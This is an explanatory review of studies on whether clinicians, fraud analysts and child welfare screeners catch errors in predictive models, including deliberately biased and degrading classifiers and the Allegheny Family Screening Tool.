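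Subgroup tests are easy to get wrong. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from different hospitals, 40 of the 117 models appeared to have a racial difference in AUC, which may have reflected differences between the hospitals. Another mistake is to treat several X-rays of one patient as independent. When the team did this after shuffling race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, 52% of tests still showed a difference in false alarms, compared with the roughly 5% expected.

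If radiologists miss a disease more often in one group and the test treats their labels as correct, a model that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for that group.

### Evidence that can settle each case

| Expert and model | Possible reason | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | The model is wrong | Patient outcomes, and new data in which the suspected shortcut no longer works |
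| Disagree | The expert is wrong | Patient outcomes that do not depend on the expert's judgement |
| Disagree | They have different targets | A comparison of each with the outcome it is meant to predict |
| Agree | A hidden signal affects some patients | Error rates by group within each hospital, using reliable labels |

Several reasons can apply at once. In child welfare, for instance, a caseworker and a risk score may have different targets, and either may also be wrong.

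Testing a model on data from new sites can show whether it has merely learned the peculiarities of one place. The knee team repeatedly trained its model on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth. On average, the model accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain at the unseen site, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. But models can also recognise race in X-rays from unseen hospitals, so a diagnostic model may still be wrong to use a signal that remains predictive on new data.

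## Experiments on whether explanations help experts catch errors

A risk analyst who reviews a model before launch can study an explanation at length and ask for more cases, but experts who use a model in their daily work see its explanations while deciding about a patient or a payment. To test whether explanations help in that situation, researchers compare the decisions experts make when they see only the model's score with those they make when they also see an explanation.

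### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps helped hospital clinicians catch a fault built into a model. According to the medical news publication The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states completed the online survey. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

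Each clinician read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. Two vignettes came without model predictions, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

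The trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces, describes three biases. Each clinician encountered only one of them:

- **Pneumonia:** a high score for every patient aged 80 or over.
- **Heart failure:** a high score for every patient with a body-mass index of 30 or more.
- **COPD:** a high score whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter.

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. If a score was above 50 out of 100, clinicians in the explanation group also saw a heat map over the X-ray. Nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were using.

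| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73% |
| Standard model, score only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model, score and heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, score only | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model, score and heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, which is the error the biased models were built to make. Heat maps recovered about a fifth of the loss, but Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that the 4.4-point gain over baseline from the standard model with heat maps was significant.

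The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the biased pneumonia model's heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the faults in such maps and stop relying on the model's predictions.

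To benefit from the map, a clinician has to know that it shows what affected the score, realise that bones are a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then discount the score. The accuracy figures do not show which step failed; a clinician may, for example, have found the map odd and trusted the score anyway.

Each clinician also saw only three cases with a biased model, too few to work out that it gave every patient over 80 a high score. Clinicians would see more cases with longer use, although physicians can fail to notice a model getting worse. The participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and specialists who know more about heat maps might have done better.

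### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied a task in which explanations might save time as well as prevent errors. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer and approved or declined each one. The retailer's model had scored all the purchases in the middle range, where its predictions were uncertain and a person would normally decide.

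In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details and history of each purchase. In the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they saw an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which follows how a prediction changes along the branches of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The researchers chose a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

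| Condition | Purchases | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

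With the score, the analysts were 15 seconds faster but hardly more accurate than guessing. The 11-point fall in accuracy was significant at the study's 10% threshold for false positives, but not at the more common 5%. Accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but these differences were not significant, and no explanation method restored the accuracy the analysts had with the data only.

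The three methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter and gave it the most favourable ratings. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45%. For the same purchase, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features, so an analyst's impression of the model depended heavily on the method.

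### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, who reviewed purchases they had not seen before. This time 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, and they reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

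The team added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If analysts did as well with these as with real explanations, any benefit from the real ones could not be due to their content.

The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions, because the retailer cares more about some errors than others. For a purchase worth v dollars, the team used these values:

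- **Approving a legitimate purchase** earns 4v, made up of the sale itself and 3v in expected later purchases.
- **Declining a legitimate purchase** loses 0.8v. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase (0.5v) and a 10% chance of never returning (0.1 × 3v).
- **Approving a fraudulent purchase** costs 3v, which covers the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Percent dollar regret is the total loss divided by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions:

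regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases declined + 3 × value of fraud approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

Suppose two analysts each review ten purchases of $100, two of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 8 × $400 = $3,200. One analyst catches both frauds but declines two legitimate purchases, losing $160, or 5% of that total. The other approves all ten and loses $600, or 19%, even though both analysts are 80% accurate.

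| Condition | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
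| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

The score made analysts much faster, partly because they escalated fewer purchases and the team counted each escalation as ten extra minutes. It also made them more accurate, but regret barely changed because the improvement came from declining fewer legitimate purchases, and wrongly declining a purchase is the cheaper error.

None of the real explanations made the analysts significantly more accurate than the score alone by any measure of correctness, and both SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down. Regret was about the same with fake explanations as with real ones.

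LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, which shows that accuracy can be misleading here. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, higher than in any condition.

These results do not prove that explanations have no effect. With about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real change in the share the analysts caught. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would make SHAP look slower than it is. The cost values are also uncertain, because the team set them after the experiment and had no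 data on how often customers abandon a declined purchase.

### Why the two fraud studies disagree

The studies' results differ most clearly on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the first experiment may have misled the analysts. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the purchases in the first two stages, which would be reasonable if they expected fraud to be rare, but half the purchases were fraudulent.

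The different mix of purchases does not fully explain the disagreement. If the analysts in the second experiment had made errors at the same rates on an evenly split sample, their accuracy would have been about 65% with the data only, 69% with the score and 64–65% with real explanations, so the score would still have helped. The analysts must therefore have behaved differently in the two experiments, whether because of their expectations, the option to escalate or chance.

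Neither experiment provides good evidence that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate, so the studies disagree less about explanations than they seem to. In the first study, explanations looked useful because analysts did so badly with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues say it found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

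### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses people who do the job, real cases from that job, and a measure that accounts for the consequences of different errors. Many studies instead ask volunteers to predict a model's output from its explanation, a task hardly anyone has to do at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research in which success at that task did not predict whether explanations helped people make real decisions.

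A fair test also needs a condition in which experts see the model's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a study that lacked this condition. Five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery with a model and its SHAP explanations than with no model, but the predictions alone might have helped just as much.

A test of whether experts catch errors must also include cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately. Jabbour and colleagues did this and included a group that saw only the model's scores. However, their clinicians diagnosed patients in an online survey, and the study counted every wrong diagnosis equally. The fraud studies used real purchases, and the later one also measured costs, but neither included a deliberately faulty model. They are therefore better evidence of how explanations work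 in everyday use than of whether experts can recognise a biased model.

Experts' time is the main obstacle to better tests. The three fraud analysts were all the partner company had, so the researchers could randomise the purchases but not the people. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) suggest screening explanations with simulated users before testing them with experts. Researchers train a separate model on the information an expert would see and check whether adding the explanation helps it find the right answer. In the fraud setting, this gave the same negative result as the experiment with analysts.

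*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which describes that simulation, also measured how well explanations matched the features analysts associate with fraud. TreeInterpreter's and SHAP's explanations matched better than LIME's. An organisation choosing a method by this measure would therefore have preferred those two, although neither had improved the analysts' decisions.

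### Poor formats and lack of training

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments used poor formats or gave experts too little practice. In interviews, the fraud analysts partly agreed. They asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data, and for information on how accurate past explanations had been. They also said that they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, which the experiment did not provide. With such feedback, they might learn to use explanations better.

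Chen and Talwalkar describe evidence that the format matters. Participants had to match documents, as a stand-in for choosing reviewers for scientific papers. The group that saw standard explanations made significantly worse decisions than the group without explanations, although most of them found the highlighted text helpful. Another group saw highlights of passages the two documents shared, and did better than both other groups. This supports designing aids for a particular task, but these highlights did not explain the model, and the participants were not experts in choosing reviewers.

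*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of explaining a model's predictions to 39 nurses and physicians. The model predicted which hospital patients were likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Attribution explanations scored each input's contribution to the prediction, counterfactuals showed what would have to change for the predicted risk to fall, and rules listed conditions that were enough for the model to predict high risk.

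Clinicians preferred attribution. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated its effect on their trust at 0.54, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. They also found it easiest to understand, and it had the largest effect on which facts they considered important. About three-quarters wanted a short list of the main inputs rather than a full list.

The format clinicians liked best was of the same general type as those that had failed to help the fraud analysts, who saw short attribution lists, and Jabbour's clinicians, who saw attribution heat maps. This counts against the argument that a poor format was to blame. Better attribution displays may still exist, but clinicians' preference for a display is not evidence that it improves their decisions.

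Brown and colleagues did not measure whether explanations improved decisions. All five of their patient cases were high-risk, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so participants never had to reject a false warning.

The case for training is somewhat stronger. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 35 of which identified training as important. Studies that trained clinicians to use the tools and their explanations reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. This doesn't show that training would have helped the clinicians in Jabbour's study catch a biased model. An experiment could test that by training half the participants on examples of faulty explanations before showing everyone new cases.

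The review's evidence on explanations is mixed. Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the model easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. However, 22 studies, including some of those 38, found that the format mattered, and that some formats increased mental effort or led clinicians to rely too much on the model. Many of the review's comparisons were between clinicians with and without AI, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

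### What experts prefer and what improves their decisions

Experts' opinions of explanations often don't match how the explanations affect their work. In the second fraud experiment, analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, even though LIME had the highest regret of any condition. They recognised the fake explanations as poor and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were no worse and they did not escalate more purchases.

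Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust used clinicians' own reports of it, while only six measured whether trust matched the model's reliability.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and looked separately at trust, decisions and the acceptance of wrong predictions. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of them found a benefit. In one of the other four, clinicians followed 86% of the recommendations that had deliberately been made wrong.

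The review rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they had fewer than ten clinicians. Some of the better studies found little benefit. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The last increase was not significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with heat maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

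*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations reduced automation bias, although they also increased over-reliance for some participants. This result is more encouraging, but the test was weak. The study asked 23 health professionals whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, first in five cases with a model's score and then in five with a score and an explanation. In one case in each set, the model wrongly recommended discharge because it did not account for cancer emergencies. These two cases described different patients, so one may have been easier to get right.

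The two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that found a safety benefit used explanations designed to counter over-reliance. One presented contrasting explanations, and the other added friction to the decision.

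## Child welfare workers overriding a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who think somebody is neglecting a child can call a county hotline. The county receives about 15,000 such calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener recommends whether an investigator should visit the family. If the screener misses a real danger, the child can die, but an unnecessary investigation can traumatize the family.

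Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given these workers risk scores. Unlike the clinicians and fraud analysts in the experiments above, the workers often have information about a case missing from the model's data.

### What the tool predicts and who can override it

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. These made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The screener talks to the caller and can search the county's data warehouse for records of the children and adults involved, including earlier reports, foster care and arrests. Before 2016, screeners had little guidance on how to use these records.

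The model uses the same warehouse. Its inputs include earlier reports, court and jail records, and birth records, but not race. It estimates the probability that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The designers dropped this second prediction in 2018, along with data on public assistance, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

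The tool converts the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, and workers see only the highest score for any child in the report, with no explanation. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could override by documenting the reasons. In such cases, later versions show a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number, and a supervisor can still override it. The supervisor makes the final decision on every report. Investigators who later visit the family do not see the score.

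### A fault that showed workers wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so a family's history could be missing from the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether workers follow wrong scores. They recalculated the scores from corrected records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close. After excluding cases in which workers saw no score or had no choice, they had 11,802 reports.

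The researchers first checked whether workers used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but which reports it chose changed. Among cases with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| Cases | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases shown as mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
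| Shown score of 11–15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

The 66% includes the wrongly flagged cases, so workers must have followed correct flags somewhat more often than that. They still sent most of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation, but these decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit.

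Workers compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cases that should have been mandatory had about the same chance of investigation whatever score the workers saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers' decisions differed clearly only in the highest range.

The investigators' decisions support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not simply following it.

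### Why live evidence is stronger, and its limits

Unlike the clinicians in Jabbour's online survey, the Allegheny workers were making real decisions about children, with their usual information and colleagues nearby. The wrong scores were not part of a test, and researchers could not ethically have shown them on purpose. The study is therefore better evidence of what experienced workers do in their jobs.

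However, these workers were well placed to correct the fault because they could still find the history missing from the score in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that many workers had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and that newer staff might rely on the score more. The result gives little evidence about whether workers can correct faults that leave no trace in the records, such as a model giving a true fact too much weight.

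The researchers also had no random assignment, and they judged correctness by the model's own recalculated score, not by whether the child was in danger. Some scores had also changed because the county had since revised its records of who was involved, such as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation can prompt such revisions, so the workers' decisions might look better matched to the recalculated scores than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these revisions affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

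Workers who relied on the records could also compensate for a wrong score without realising it was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

### Information missing from the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how workers decide when to disagree with a risk-scoring tool. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners took 32 calls during the observations, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool. Two supervisors made 14 decisions.

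Workers relied heavily on the details of the allegation and on what they knew about the caller. In one case, a father's records seemed to have raised the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a visiting relative who seemed dangerous and was not in the model's data, so the workers sent the case for investigation.

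Workers also considered why somebody was calling. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a dispute, and every report can raise the score. A screener who hears both parents may conclude that the reports stem more from the dispute than from danger to the child. Since 2018, the model has included the type of allegation, but only in broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict".

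Workers need to know what information the score leaves out before they can correct for it. The county told them little about the model because it feared they would manipulate its inputs. Workers learned about the model by guessing scores before seeing them, or by leaving out a family member and running the tool again. Many of their beliefs were right, but some workers wrongly thought that the type of allegation had little or no effect on the score. A worker who believes this may count a serious allegation twice, once through the score and again when deciding whether to override it.

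Some workers also felt pressure to agree with the score. They knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often workers overrode mandatory investigations, and some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. Others had stopped sending feedback because the replies only explained why the score was right. A low override rate could therefore mean that the model is accurate or that workers are reluctant to challenge it.

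The study shows how 13 people in one office worked, but it did not test whether their overrides were correct. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners do not learn what happened to the families, except in rare cases such as a death, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. They can still be right about a plain fact, such as a father being in jail.

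### Present safety and removal within two years

Workers can disagree with the model even when both have the same facts, because they assess different risks. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, but screeners told Cheng and colleagues that they look for present danger. They said they ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents use drugs.

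Suppose a family has a long history with the county, but the current report is only about a teenager who misses school. A high score may correctly predict a removal next year while the worker correctly judges that the teenager is safe today. A small child who is home alone tonight may need help immediately but have a low score if the family has no records.

Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm. Workers pointed out that courts sometimes order foster care because of conflict between children and parents, without any abuse, and that many children in difficulty stay at home. The county does not consistently distinguish removal from harm when it describes the score. The Department of Human Services (DHS) page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years", whereas a report by Allegheny County DHS (2024) says the tool estimates the probability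 of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal.

The score can still be useful even though its target differs from the workers'. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that long-term risk could complement their focus on immediate safety, but they were unsure how to combine the two. Others thought long-term risk should not affect the decision. More accurate predictions would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what screening is for.

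### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is hard to tell whether the workers or the model are more accurate because of the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes become known. The county learns whether an investigation would lead to a child's removal only if it carries one out.

Suppose workers decline to investigate 200 children with high scores, and later reports lead courts to remove 20 of them from their homes within two years. According to these records, the model's predictions were correct for 10% of the children. If investigators had visited all 200, they might have found grounds to remove 60, raising that figure to 30%. They might also have arranged help that prevented some of the 20 removals. The records cannot show whether either would have happened.

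Workers also can't always tell from the outcome whether they made the right decision. If a worker sends a family for investigation and no removal follows, the visit may have been unnecessary, or it may have brought help that kept the child safe at home. The model learned from the same incomplete records, since it was trained to predict removals using data on children the county had investigated.

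Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The policy would have been correct for 51.0% of children, while the workers, who used the model's scores, were correct for 46.5%.

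The county then supplied corrected data, which reversed the result. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model was correct 48.4% of the time and the workers 50.4%. The researchers no longer think their data show which is more accurate.

One remedy is to measure an outcome that is known whether or not the county investigates, such as a hospital admission for an injury. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimon and Mills, who randomised workers' access to a similar tool elsewhere and found that access reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries. This is stronger evidence that such a tool can help, although it does not show which overrides were right.

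### Racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues mainly asked whether the workers made racial differences in investigation rates larger or smaller. Stapleton and colleagues give the corrected figures, which cover reports from January 2015 to May 2018.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
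| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the workers'. It would also have led to more children being investigated overall, which could account for part of the difference, but the ratio between the two groups' rates would still have been larger, at 1.36 compared with 1.16. In their original analysis, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern at every threshold they tried from 10 to 20.

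Workers said the tool gave scores that were too high to families with many public records and too low to families who could afford private services. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so correcting for this would reduce the racial gap, though most workers did not describe that as a deliberate aim. In one case, a family with a score of 20 had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would achieve nothing. Some workers also allowed for racial bias among the people who make reports.

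Rittenhouse and colleagues studied how the tool changed the workers' decisions by comparing 79,725 reports from before and after the launch. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and this gap then fell by 3.3 points. The fall was largest, at 6.0 points, among reports with scores of 18 to 20, most of which the tool sends for investigation by default. The gap in removals within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 points, although this estimate is less certain.

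Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to workers' freedom to disagree with the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute it to a default that limits this freedom. Both can be right, because Cheng's study compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and Rittenhouse's compares them with workers who don't have it. The second comparison is more relevant to the county's choice, since nobody designed the tool to make decisions by itself. But it isolates the tool's effect only if the gap would not have narrowed anyway, and in the yearly figures the overall gap widened again after the initial fall. Two of the three researchers on Rittenhouse's study also built the tool and still work with the county.

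A smaller gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, perhaps because of poverty, equal rates could leave some of them unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7. However, they measured maltreatment by foster care placement, and could only estimate a range because of the missing outcomes.

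### The county's case and its critics

The county argues that workers cannot read hundreds of records for every call and that the tool summarises them quickly but leaves the decision to people. Erin Dalton, its director of human services, says in NCJA's *Child welfare and AI debate mirrors criminal system's struggle* that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county also cites an ethical review, which approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier practice.

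Rittenhouse and colleagues provide some support. They measured how often workers declined to investigate a report and a court then removed a child within six months. After the launch, this fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. An earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers had more mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, decisions to investigate became more accurate, but decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate.

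Critics say the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger because poor families have more records with public agencies. The county replied that for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score. This only partly answers the objection, since poorer families may also have more public health or criminal records. In the Associated Press investigation *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, Ho and Burke (2022) questioned the tool's reliability and its effect on racial disparities. The county disputed several points in the article. A version published by the Pulitzer Center adds that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Parents may know better than anyone that a record is wrong or out of date, but because they cannot see the score, they have no chance to correct it.

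### Similar tools in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use. Illinois, however, dropped a similar tool from a private company after a short trial, Oregon stopped using an algorithm over concerns about its effect on Black families, and California abandoned plans for one.

There is still interest in using predictive analytics in child welfare. The technology company CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* describes a $6 million grant programme for such projects. In December 2026, Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* reported on a federally funded pilot in Indiana, although its algorithm will match children with foster families rather than screen reports.

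*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a tool like Allegheny's, found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. But a later study suggests that a score may not change workers' decisions much. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high or low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context.

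The workers in Allegheny gave the same reasons, sometimes backed by a specific fact. Without such a fact, "missing context" can justify almost any override. A supervisor can't check a general feeling that the score leaves something out the way they can check whether a father is in jail.

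## Physicians using a heart-sound classifier that gets worse

The Allegheny workers could compensate for wrong scores partly because the missing history was still in the county's records. But if a physician thinks there is a murmur in a recorded heartbeat and the classifier labels the sound normal, the physician may have nothing else to check. The physician may also have to notice when a reliable classifier becomes unreliable, for example because a sensor has failed or the mix of patients has changed.

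Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people with medical training notice when a heart-sound classifier gets worse and correct for it.

### The experiment

The paper calls its 48 participants physicians, but 18 of them (37.5%) were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians. About 11% worked in cardiology.

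Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each one as normal or abnormal. This mostly meant deciding whether there was a murmur. A screen showed the patient's age group and sex, where on the body the sound came from, two pictures of the sound, and the AI's recommendation. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and after every fifth recording they rated their trust in the AI on a similar scale.

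The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. But they had set its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% over four successive blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with pictures of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. Participants got no feedback on which of their answers were right.

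Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half did the task with cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people think a case through before they can rely on a machine. They listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The physician Hong and colleagues interviewed described the same precaution. The first answers from the cognitive-forcing group also show how accurate those participants were without the AI.

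### Accuracy fell along with the classifier

With the AI's help, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Their unassisted accuracy did not change significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness probably don't explain the drop. In the last three blocks, participants did worse with the AI than without it.

The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were wrong exactly when they agreed with the AI. They agreed with 42% of the wrong recommendations, although they would have misjudged some of those recordings anyway. This is close to a 2004 result cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

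In the first block, participants instead rejected correct recommendations. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%, so they must have rejected about one or two of the nine correct ones.

Few people realised that the AI was getting worse. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the AI. Someone who knew the right answers would have spotted the decline quickly. The instructions said that the AI recognised 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones, or 93% of an even mix. A classifier that accurate would make four or more errors in a block of ten recordings only about once in 280 blocks, and this one made four in the second block.

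Participants still overrode many wrong recommendations, much as the Allegheny workers corrected for wrong scores without necessarily knowing the tool was faulty. An override protects one patient, but nobody repairs the classifier if the physician never concludes that it is failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, should share the responsibility.

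### Judging first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing, in which participants judged before seeing the recommendation, to help them reject wrong recommendations. Over the whole experiment, this group was about as accurate as the group that saw the recommendation first. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

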